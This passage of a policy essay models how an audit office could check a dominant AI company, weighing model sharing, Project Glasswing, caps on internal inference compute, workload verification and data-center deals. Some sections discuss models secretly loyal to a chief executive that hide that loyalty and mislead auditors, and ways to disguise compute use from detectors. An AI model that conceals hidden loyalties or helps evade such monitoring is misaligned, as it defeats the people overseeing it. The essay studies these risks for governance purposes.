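At *r* = 0.5, sharing the model lowers the company's chance of winning by less than four percentage points, while spreading the chips lowers it by 22. Sharing the model does less because the new model multiplies the company's work by only 10, while the extra chips multiply it by 300. If each copy of the new model were worth more than 300 copies of the old one, sharing the model would do more than spreading the chips. Getting the new model triples the office's chance of winning, but only from 1.8% to 5.5%.

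A few percentage points in the chance of success could affect whether someone tries to seize power. Forethought suggests that many such people may be opportunists, who act only if they happen to be in a position to succeed. Someone who expects prison after a failed attempt, and won't act without a 95% chance of success, would go ahead at 98.2% but not at 94.5%, while someone who would accept a 90% chance would go ahead in either case.

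Sharing the model helps a coalition much more. If 100 audit offices pool their efforts and all have the new model, the company's lead is 3 to 1 and its chance of winning at *r* = 0.5 falls to about 63%. If they had the old model, the lead would be 30 to 1 and the company would win 85% of the time. Sharing lowers the company's chance of beating the coalition by 21 percentage points. Matching the company would take 300 offices with the new model or 3,000 with the old one.

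The world has enough compute for such a coalition. Epoch AI estimates that everyone else combined had six to nine times as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025. At *r* = 0.5, a company facing opponents with six times its compute would win 29% of the time if they had the same model, and 56% if its model were worth ten of theirs. But those opponents would have to take chips away from their own customers and agree on a plan, and each would be tempted to leave the expense to the others. If the 100 offices lost half of their effort to poor coordination, the company's chance would rise back from 63% to 71%.

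The offices may do better acting separately when they need only one success. If each brings its own lawsuit against a project and the company spreads its chips evenly over the 100 cases, the company wins each case 63% of the time but almost never wins all of them. This holds only if the cases are independent, and they may be less independent if judges read one another's rulings.

### When more copies can't replace a better model

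All these figures assume that ten copies of the old model can do what one copy of the new model does. Tests of two of Anthropic's models suggest that this depends on the task. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When each model tried to crash open-source programs through about 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 mild crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. But Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

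The researchers also asked both models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

By these counts, a copy of Mythos Preview was worth about two copies of Opus 4.6 for causing mild crashes and about 90 for exploiting Firefox. The number for taking complete control is unknown, because Opus 4.6 may have had a small chance of success on each run or none.

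When the old model can't do a task, sharing the new one gives the office an ability it didn't have. In a contest at *r* = 0.5, the office's chance of winning is still only 5.5%. But many tasks that matter for keeping power in check aren't contests of effort, and a few copies of the model may be enough for those.

### Uses that may need few copies

When a model is shared, anyone with access can test what it can do. A legislature can't regulate a capability it doesn't know exists. Forethought warns that a small group could have far more powerful AI than anyone else realises, and noted in April 2025 that nothing required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

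A thorough test of a model can be cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found had been there for 27 years, and the run that found it cost under $50. An office that could afford only one such run would probably have missed the flaw and underestimated the model. With $20,000, it could have learned nearly as much as Anthropic did, though it would still struggle to learn what the model can do with trillions of tokens on one task.

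**Auditing a model for hidden loyalties** requires more than permission to use it. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while every team with access to the training data found it. A mandate that covers only use of the model would give auditors no more access than the team that failed.

The data can also be enormous. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, reported training its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. Running that many tokens through GPT-6 Astra once would cost $180 million at list price. Auditors could read a sample or use a cheaper model to pick out suspicious documents, but either way they might miss the few documents that matter.

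Auditing is also partly a contest, and Forethought worries that audits could fail if the company's AI researchers did much more work on hiding loyalties than the auditors did on finding them. If the company put all 300,000 of its research chips into hiding a loyalty, the office would find it 5.5% of the time at *r* = 0.5. But a plot that took over the company's whole research program would be hard to hide from its staff. If the plotters could use only 3,000 chips without attracting attention, the office would find the loyalty 37% of the time. Auditors can also share detection methods with one another without using any chips.

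The shared model may be unreliable for auditing itself. If it is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, it could help conceal that loyalty, and extra copies would do the same. Auditors therefore need a capable model from another developer, or methods that don't depend on trusting a model.

**Finding one's own worst vulnerabilities.** A few hundred runs of Mythos Preview on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, one of them 16 years old. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate how likely each file was to contain a flaw, then searched the most likely files first. A public body could search its most important systems the same way for a few hundred thousand dollars.

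The office wouldn't find every flaw. If a flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning up in any one run, the office would have a 1% chance of finding it in a thousand runs, while an attacker who could afford 300,000 runs would have a 95% chance. A modest budget protects the office from attackers with similar budgets, but much less from the company.

**Getting strategic advice.** For $5,000 at list price, GPT-6 Astra could write 100 million tokens about a single decision, far more than a committee could read. If Forethought is right that extra workers add little to strategy, the company would gain little by spending 300 times as much. The adviser's quality and honesty matter more than how much it writes. Sharing the model equalizes quality, but a model secretly loyal to the company could still give the company's opponents bad advice.

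**Recognizing an attack.** One copy of a model may be enough to examine a suspicious message. Anthropic's May update on its work with defenders, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes how Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Looking for attacks that nobody suspects takes more compute. For a hypothetical ministry whose 10,000 employees each receive 50 emails of 500 tokens a day, having GPT-6 Astra read every email would cost $2,500 a day. An attacker could raise that bill by sending more emails, though a cheaper model could do most of the reading.

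Attackers may also need few copies. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and by morning they had a working exploit. If the company shared such a model with everyone, the audit office could protect itself better, but it would also have many more potential attackers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic dealt with this problem by choosing who could use the model. In April 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give Mythos Preview to selected organizations for defensive work rather than make it generally available. It named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

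The partners received compute along with the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. The credits would buy at most 800 billion output tokens at $125 per million, the price Anthropic set for later use. At the illustrative rate of 1,000 tokens per second per chip, the company's 300,000 research chips could produce that many in 45 minutes, while the office's thousand chips would need about nine days.

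Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, using that modest amount of compute or less. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. These results come from Anthropic and its partners, but they are good evidence that defenders can achieve a lot without a large share of the world's chips.

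Repairs were much slower. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By the same date it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design repairs. Meanwhile, companies had used Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy, to repair over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also had the staff and authority to fix them.

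A November count by VulnCheck, an outside company that sells information about software flaws, was worse. According to its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and only 217 fixes. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous two months. The count of fixes is probably too low, because VulnCheck had traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and the ledger leaves out what partners repaired in their own products. Some of the findings may also be wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess.

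On a favorable reading, Glasswing gave defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By then, the operators of browsers, banks and cloud services would have had time to fix the most dangerous flaws in their software. A general release in April would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders. Withholding it from everyone would have left defenders less prepared when other companies caught up.

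The unfavorable reading is that a private company decided who could prepare. Anthropic picked the initial partners and set the security requirements for about 150 organizations it added in June. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible reason to choose them, but nobody had given Anthropic the authority to choose. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was apparently still negotiating terms, and noted that Anthropic sells a security product that protects against the threat it was publicizing.

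Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* what it means when AI companies can "set the terms of the partnerships and invite people in". She also doubted how much organizations with few resources would benefit. Outsiders also had trouble judging the results. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic said that publishing a flaw before it was fixed would help attackers. Its agreements with partners also included confidentiality terms, which it said the partners had requested. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic later relaxed these terms so that partners could share their findings with governments,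 the press and the public.

Both readings seem right, because they concern different questions. Glasswing strengthened some important defenses against outside hackers, but it wasn't designed to check Anthropic, and none of the named partners was a legislature, a court or a body that audits AI companies. An August expansion, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), let many more customers benefit from the successor to Mythos Preview, but they received only specific outputs, such as suggested repairs and alerts, and couldn't question the model directly. This restriction limits misuse, and the outputs may be all a hospital needs to fix its software, but they would not let an audit office find out what else the model can do or whom it serves.

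The US government also had power over access. Anthropic reported that the government had issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Customers could use Mythos 5 in August, but the episode suggests that a public body relying on a shared model may need the goodwill of a government as well as a company.

### When sharing alone is a check

Sharing a model is a real check on power when a modest amount of AI work is enough and the people who get the model can act on what they learn. If an audit office discovers for $20,000 that the company's model can break into military computers, it can use that finding without running 300 times as many copies, as long as parliament listens and the army can repair its systems in time. The office also needs access to the model about as early as the company has it, and a right to keep using it that the company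 can't withdraw during a dispute.

Sharing the model is only a partial check when the other side's effort affects the outcome but doesn't decide it, as in a search for hidden loyalties or rare software flaws. Its effect then depends largely on whether weaker actors work together. At *r* = 0.5, 34 offices with the new model can bring the company's chance of winning down to 75%, compared with 334 offices with the old one. Sharing therefore reduces the size of a useful coalition by a factor of about ten, but someone still has to organize it.

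Sharing alone does almost nothing for a single weak opponent in a race where the amount of work decides the winner. At *r* = 1, it raises the office's chance of winning from 0.03% to 0.3%. Weapons research and the development of the next AI model may resemble such a race. Sharing also comes too late if the company's leader already controls the army. If the shared model is secretly loyal to him, sharing could leave his opponents worse off, because they would be relying on advice that serves him.

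## Limits on inference compute and on control of data centers

In a race where the amount of AI work decides the winner, a lone audit office that gets the company's model is still almost certain to lose. To give it a better chance, a government would have to change who can use the chips. Seven measures could accompany a model-access mandate:

- A *cap on total compute* limits how many chips one actor may control.
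- A *cap on internal use* limits the share of its compute that a developer may use for itself instead of for customers.
- *Joint approval* means that several people have to agree before a project may use a lot of compute.
- *Reserved capacity* is computing power that its owner must keep available for auditors, rivals or the public.
- *Equal treatment* obliges cloud companies to offer every customer the same prices and the same place in the queue.
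- *Separation* stops one company from both owning a cloud and developing models.
- *Public compute* consists of chips that a public body owns.

The table applies these measures to the running example and gives the company's chance of winning a contest at *r* = 0.5.

| Measure | Company's chips on the project | Office's chips | Lead | Company wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 1,000 | 300 to 1 | 94.5% |
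| Total cap of 500,000 chips | 150,000 | 1,000 | 150 to 1 | 92.5% |
| Internal-use cap of 10% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 1% of the company's chips reserved for the office | 300,000 | 11,000 | 27 to 1 | 83.9% |
| Public cluster of 24,000 chips, all for the office | 300,000 | 25,000 | 12 to 1 | 77.6% |
| Joint approval, equal treatment or separation | 300,000 | 1,000 | 300 to 1 | 94.5% |

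The second row assumes that the company still gives 30% of its chips to the project. If the company took chips from its customers instead, it could keep all 300,000 on the project, and the total cap would not help the office.

Giving a chip to the weaker side narrows the lead far more than taking one from the stronger side. A cap would have to remove 290,000 of the project's chips to bring its lead down to 10 to 1, while moving about 26,000 of them to the office would have the same effect. This is because the contest formula depends only on the ratio of efforts. In Hirshleifer's alternative, which depends on the difference, moving 26,000 chips would close less than a fifth of the gap. A reserve also helps less if many users divide it. If 100 offices shared the 10,000 reserved chips, the company would still have a lead of 273 to 1 over each of them.

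The measures in the last row change who can direct or withhold the chips, but not how many chips each side has.

Requiring joint approval reduces the inequality between a chief executive who can direct the whole fleet and everyone else in the company. Forethought suggests that compute-intensive AI research projects could need sign-off from more people and deeper review, because they carry the greatest risk of producing hidden loyalties that nobody else can detect. If the rule applied only to projects of 10,000 chips or more, an executive could avoid it by ordering forty projects of 7,500 chips each, so the rule would have to count projects with the same purpose together. Approval by three managers whom the chief executive can dismiss would be a weak check, and Forethought separately recommends strong, independent boards.

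Equal treatment and separation are rules aimed at the power of cloud companies. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) describes compute as monopolized at key points in the supply chain by one or a few firms. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* proposes more competition among compute providers and fairer conditions for firms that make models. In a shortage, a cloud company with its own AI laboratory could serve that laboratory first. Equal treatment would forbid this, and separating the laboratory from the cloud business would remove the motive. But separation would affect OpenAI and Anthropic much less than Google, because they already rent most of their chips. Neither rule would stop a rich developer from renting a million chips.

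### A cap on internal use, step by step

Among these measures, a cap on internal use addresses the objection most directly because it limits the owner's copies of the model without limiting what customers can buy. The closest published proposal comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. In response, the institute proposed thresholds for research activities likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications or making AI research safer.

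This is an incentive, which is weaker than a cap, and its main purpose is to manage very fast AI progress. But the institute also names concentration of power as a risk, because the models a company uses internally could become far more capable than those available to the public.

Suppose a law goes further and lets the company use at most 10% of its compute to run the model for its own purposes. The company has 400,000 chips serving customers, 300,000 training new models and 300,000 running copies for its project. It would have to take 200,000 chips off the project.

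A law that limits inference compute would most naturally measure it in chip time, converted to H100-equivalents. A limit in tokens would favor very large models, because each of their tokens takes more compute and may do more work. The law also needs to set the period over which use is averaged. If a company could use 10% of its fleet for a project, averaged over a year, it could put the entire fleet on that project for 36 days, which might be long enough to decide an election. Averaged over a week, the same limit would allow less than 17 hours.

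The developer has the detailed records of how its compute is used. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how much compute a developer uses for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for internal inference and for customers. The paper rates this as moderately to highly feasible, since companies probably track compute closely to control costs, and identifies sorting the uses as the likely main difficulty. If the developer rents its chips, a regulator can also check its report against the chip owner's records, but there is no such independent record if the developer owns its data centers. For example, if the owner's bills show a million chips and the developer's report accounts for 900,000, the regulator knows that 100,000 are missing.

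Developers might resist publishing these figures because competitors could learn from them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that a developer could give sensitive compute figures to third parties under confidentiality agreements or to regulators in private reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests a simpler indicator that compares what a developer spends on inference for AI research with what it spends on human researchers' salaries.

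**How to tell the uses apart.** In reinforcement learning, a model answers practice problems and the developer then adjusts its weights. The answering is inference done for training. If the law counts it as internal use, the cap will restrict training too, but if it counts as training, the company could give its copies real tasks from the project and call them practice. The law also has to classify engineers' use of the model to repair the customer service, and staff tests of the model for dangerous behavior. An exemption for safety testing would be sensible, but the company might then describe much of its other work as testing.

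The regulator wouldn't need to tell the company's marketing plans apart from its political plans, because both would count toward the cap. This is an advantage over rules about purpose, which require someone to check what the copies are doing.

Anthropic spends about two-thirds of its compute budget on its own work, so a 10% cap on all research would end most of it. A workable cap would have to cover a narrower category, as the one in the example does.

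Efficiency gains weaken a cap on the company's chips. If each copy of the model needed a tenth of the chip time, the company's permitted 100,000 chips would do as much work as a million do now. The office would keep pace if it got the same improvement, but a model-access mandate covers only the weights, and much of the gain may come from software for running them, which the company could keep to itself. If that software doubled the output of the company's chips, its lead over the office would rise from 100:1 to 200:1. A percentage cap also allows more chips as the fleet grows, since 10% of four million chips is 400,000. A fixed number would avoid this, but lawmakers would have to revise it as chips and software improved.

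Affiliated firms can weaken a limit on inference compute. A company could sell compute to a separate firm that its chief executive owns, and the seller's records would show an ordinary customer. Real arrangements can also be hard to classify. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from this since a renegotiation in April 2026. A regulator could reasonably attribute the chips running those models to either company or to neither.

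The law could count all firms under common control as one, along with any others that let the developer direct their work. For training, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly proposes counting all the compute that a developer uses on the way to a finished system, in order to close loopholes. It also suggests that policymakers consider regulating developers or families of models instead of single models.

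### Checking what the chips are doing

A regulator also needs to verify the company's reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Most recent research is about verifying the division, and the results are much better when nobody is trying to cheat.

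*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption, network traffic and processor use. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. If a classifier missed 5% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 5% of other jobs, and one job in a hundred was hidden training, only about 16% of the jobs it flagged would be training. According to the paper, power consumption alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

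An owner can also change how its work looks from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applied three detection rules to modeled power traces, using 200 five-minute traces for each kind of work. Five kinds of work that weren't training had power patterns similar to training, and every rule classified them as training at least 97% of the time. One of the five was inference that arrived in regular bursts, so the company could make its project look like training, which the cap doesn't limit, by sending its requests in regular bursts. Two of the rules also detected real training only 59% and 47% of the time when the chips worked asynchronously.

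Measurements from inside the chips may be harder to fool. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses data from 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated ones. The researchers had disguised 59 of the training workloads as inference or as something other than machine learning. The paper contrasts its approach with WAVE, an existing method that identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% overhead, so an hour of work would take 13 to 54 hours. Researchers were still working on this problem in November 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that feeds Nvidia H200 chips, including periods of training hidden within what the operator had declared as serving.

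Even a perfect detector of training would not be enough to enforce the company's cap, because the company has to distinguish inference for customers from inference for itself. Copies of the model use the same weights on the same chips in the same way whether they draft a contract for a customer or for the company, so measuring power or current cannot reveal who asked for the work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center, along with the time. If a regulator later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched this traffic. The paper only outlines the design and does not try to settle which work should be allowed or whether the declared work complies with the rules.

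A regulator could combine such records with spot checks on customers. Suppose the company disguises 100,000 of the project's chips as part of its customer service, which really uses another 400,000. A fifth of the apparent service would then be false. If the regulator picked 20 requests at random, weighted by the compute they used, it would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false request. Smaller diversions matter less but are harder to find. If only 1% of the service were false, the regulator would need to check about 300 requests for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

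To detect false requests, the regulator would then have to check whether each request it picked came from a real customer independent of the company. This is difficult when the customer is a reseller or a shell company. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests also affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. Existing proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers are better suited to a few large training jobs than to huge numbers of small, automated requests.

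Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Fifteen have some technical basis in commercial use, but that describes only whether the technology exists, and it assumes a cooperative operator and a user of low to medium ability. He finds none adequate against a state-level operator with strong capabilities. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked seven, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two.

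*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that verifying only aggregate figures, such as the fraction of compute used for training, will not be enough for international agreements. In the company's case, a correct total for inference would not reveal a project that used three-quarters as much compute as the company's customers did.

The published tests cover sample workloads and proposed devices. No one has yet tested whether an inspector can separate an owner's inference from its customers' across a whole data center while the owner tries to deceive the inspector. The Institute for Progress recommends hardware testbeds, prizes for verification methods and a fully verifiable data center, which would allow a realistic trial.

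### The law in late 2026

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States don't limit how much inference compute a developer may use. Ansari's September 2026 survey covers the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code. All three link obligations to training compute and add none for inference.

State laws in America don't limit inference compute. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and some of its duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. These large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't limit how much compute they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates developers' safety practices but not how much inference they run.

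A threshold on training compute does not capture the inequality between the company and the office because training happens once. Both have the same model, so the threshold gives the same result whether the user runs twenty copies or six million. Ord argues that a model below the threshold may also perform like one above it if its user runs it with enough inference compute.

Ord describes two possible fixes. Regulators could set a lower training-compute threshold for models that developers have prepared for heavy inference use, or they could test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Either fix would help regulators identify dangerous models more reliably, but neither would measure how many copies of a model are running.

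It is also unclear how well European law covers a model that a company uses only internally. Ord writes that under the EU's threshold, a model needs oversight only when its developer places it on the European market. If he is right, the company could avoid the rules by keeping its best model to itself. According to a legal analysis cited by Ansari, the Act does apply to internal systems, with narrow exceptions, but he adds that nobody has worked out how its duties would operate for inference.

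US federal proposals were still developing in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, two members of Congress circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own blueprint. OpenAI's first proposal was to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A federal law that copied California's threshold would also fail to count inference compute.

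*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, analyzes a bill that defines the models it covers by what they can do, or could do after modification, instead of by training compute. The bill also covers systems that combine several models, so it would apply to a modest model that became dangerous when many copies worked together. But identifying such a system does not by itself limit the number of copies.

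The nearest precedent for a cap on total compute is America's AI Diffusion Framework, since withdrawn, which would have limited how much computing power many countries could import. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, it would also have required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States. Its purpose was to preserve American dominance, so it shows that a government can design compute caps to make access less equal.

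A cap on internal use would fit more easily with the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) suggestion to regulate a frontier developer's activities as a whole. A company can have many models, and the cap would limit how much of its entire fleet it uses for itself.

### Public compute compared with one developer's stock

Public compute avoids most of these measurement problems because the public body decides who uses its chips, but it is hard to provide at the scale of a leading AI company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a government would need about 17,000 to match 1% of that.

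The EU has one machine of about that size, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which has around 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. OpenAI's stock is about 70 times as large, and scientists use JUPITER for much else besides AI. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five such sites would have about half a million chips. If each chip counts as one H100, that is less than a third of OpenAI's 2025 stock. Newer chips would count for more, but OpenAI's stock will also have grown by the time the sites open.

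American researchers can apply for computing time through a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. One of the pilot's machines, Vista in Texas, has 600 GH200 chips, about 1/2,800 of OpenAI's stock of chips. The government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes partnerships to give researchers more access to private companies' computing, models and data, but sets no target for the number of chips. It also recommends a financial market for compute, including forward contracts, which fix the price of a future delivery. Such contracts could help an audit office that knows it will need chips next year, but not one responding to an unexpected crisis.

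These programs exist mainly for research. An audit office would need a legal right to interrupt other users for urgent work, as well as the company's weights. A model-access mandate could supply the weights, so the two measures are more useful together than either is alone. If the whole of JUPITER ran the company's model for the office, the company's lead would fall from 300:1 to 12:1, as in the table above.

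### Costs, rivals and the power of the enforcer

Limits on compute can slow useful work. If the company uses its 300,000 chips for AI research and a cap cuts them to 100,000, its research output falls to 58% of its previous level, assuming the same penalty for parallel work as before (*λ* = 0.5). Some of the lost research might have produced medicines or better defenses against hackers. The Institute for Progress replies that slowing automated AI research doesn't have to slow innovation overall, because the freed compute can go to customers and applications. That is plausible for a cap on internal use but not for a cap on total compute, which leaves fewer chips for customers too.

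If Anthropic had to hold 1% of its compute idle for auditors and took it all from paying customers, it would lose around $600 million every six months at the rates in its 2026 filing, assuming revenue fell in proportion. It could recover part of this by selling the reserved time to customers who accept interruptions, so that the chips run ordinary jobs until an auditor needs them.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because if only the United States capped its developers, Chinese developers could catch up or move ahead. A cap on internal use would keep total U.S. compute the same, and other American firms could use the chips the capped developer gave up. But the leading U.S. developer would still do less research. The Institute for Progress therefore asks that no policy systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.

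An agreement between governments could cap inference compute on both sides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. It would preserve access to current applications, so even this strict proposal isn't designed to equalize inference compute. But tracking chips would give both governments some of the information needed for an agreement on inference.

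Limits on compute might concentrate power in whoever enforces them. A government that can decide how many chips each company uses could severely restrict an opposition party's AI supplier while exempting its own project. Forethought warns that centralizing AI development in one project would create a single point of failure and make exclusive access more likely. One of the Institute for Progress's criteria is that policies should not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

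Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends chip regulation under Plan A, a proposed deal in which America and China would each know where all the chips are. Critics had called such regulation Orwellian. The post compares them to technology companies that respond to an ordinary regulatory proposal by warning that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. This reply is reasonable as applied to a register of chips. Knowing where chips are gives a government much less power than being able to reassign them or switch them off, and a law could allow a register without granting those further powers.

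Reserved capacity can also add to the power of the executive if a minister decides who gets the chips. A parliament could instead assign fixed amounts by law to its own auditors, the courts and opposition parties, and require a vote to change those amounts. Forethought recommends oversight by several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but expects this to be harder when no one person can do it alone.

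### Scarcity and limits on building

Leicht argues that a government that tried to reduce a developer's power by blocking new data centers would make unequal access worse. Serving one more customer with a frontier model takes a lot of compute, so in the short run, giving one customer access leaves less for others. Falling prices don't solve this, because only last year's capabilities get cheaper, while the best models have kept getting more expensive. Security restrictions and political pressure narrow access further. Leicht thinks that everyone who competes with users of the best model will need it too, and that building more data centers is part of the remedy.

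The running example supports his case against limits on building. The company has a million chips and uses 300,000 for its project and 700,000 for customers and training. If a ban on construction had held it to 500,000 chips, it could still have kept 300,000 for the project, leaving 200,000 for customers and training, a cut of 71%. Smaller developers that hadn't yet built anything would suffer most from a ban.

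But more construction doesn't narrow the gap by itself. If the company doubles its fleet and keeps 30% of it for the project, it will have 600,000 chips to the office's 1,000. Leicht's argument is about how much access people get, and the objection is about how much they get relative to the largest owner. A government could accept both by allowing construction with conditions, such as reserving 5% of each new data center for public bodies.

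The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, but it also reports that the electricity grid, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction. Other countries therefore have something to offer these companies if they can provide electricity and permits more easily.

### Hosting data centers in return for access

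A country that provides land, permits and electricity for a developer's data center could ask for guaranteed access to the developer's models. Leicht suggests that countries offer cheap or reliable energy in exchange for a contract. If the developer broke its promise, the country could cut off the power, and the developer would have paid for a building it couldn't use. The developer would also have a reason to lobby against American restrictions that would force it to break the contract.

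In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht described the usual goal as parity with the American market, where businesses in the host country can buy the same models as American businesses. He estimated that a big data center now takes 18 to 24 months to build, and thought that a country able to offer a gigawatt in one to two years would be in a good position to bargain.

Existing deals don't yet show that countries can negotiate guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates had so much difficulty getting permission to import American chips that it couldn't ask for much more. Norway negotiated its data center before guaranteed access became an urgent concern, and OpenAI later withdrew from part of the plan, leaving Microsoft to build it. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble when the American side brought food standards into the talks, and OpenAI backed out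 of its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

Parity is also a limited promise. When the American government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5, Leicht pointed out that parity would have held, because nobody in America had access either. For restricted models such as those in Project Glasswing, he expects that host countries will also need security standards that satisfy Washington. Parity covers permission and perhaps price, so a British audit office with a small budget would get the same terms as an American bank but could afford far fewer tokens.

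A host country could also ask for capacity. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's data centers, a one-gigawatt site could hold roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Reserving 5% of it would give the host about 45,000 chips, nearly twice as many as JUPITER has. If all of them went to the audit office, the company's lead would fall from 300:1 to under 7:1. In a shortage, the developer would still gain 855,000 chips that it couldn't have installed as quickly at home, though it might object to losing 5% of the site.

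An ally's access could still end if the American government changed its mind. A newsletter post by Forethought proposes that middle powers seek equal commercial terms and comparable access for their militaries. To strengthen their position, it suggests that they adopt AI widely, invest in its developers and keep open the option of turning to China. It also suggests a late-stage "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centers if the United States withdrew access. That threat could start a war, and a country might never dare to carry it out. A group of countries could end the dependence by building its own frontier model, but Leicht estimates that this would cost $500 billion over four years.

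These bargains are between governments and companies, so they reduce inequality between countries more reliably than inequality within them. A ministry that negotiates 45,000 reserved chips might use them to strengthen its own position against parliament. The auditors will get a share only if the contract or a national law names them before the data center opens.
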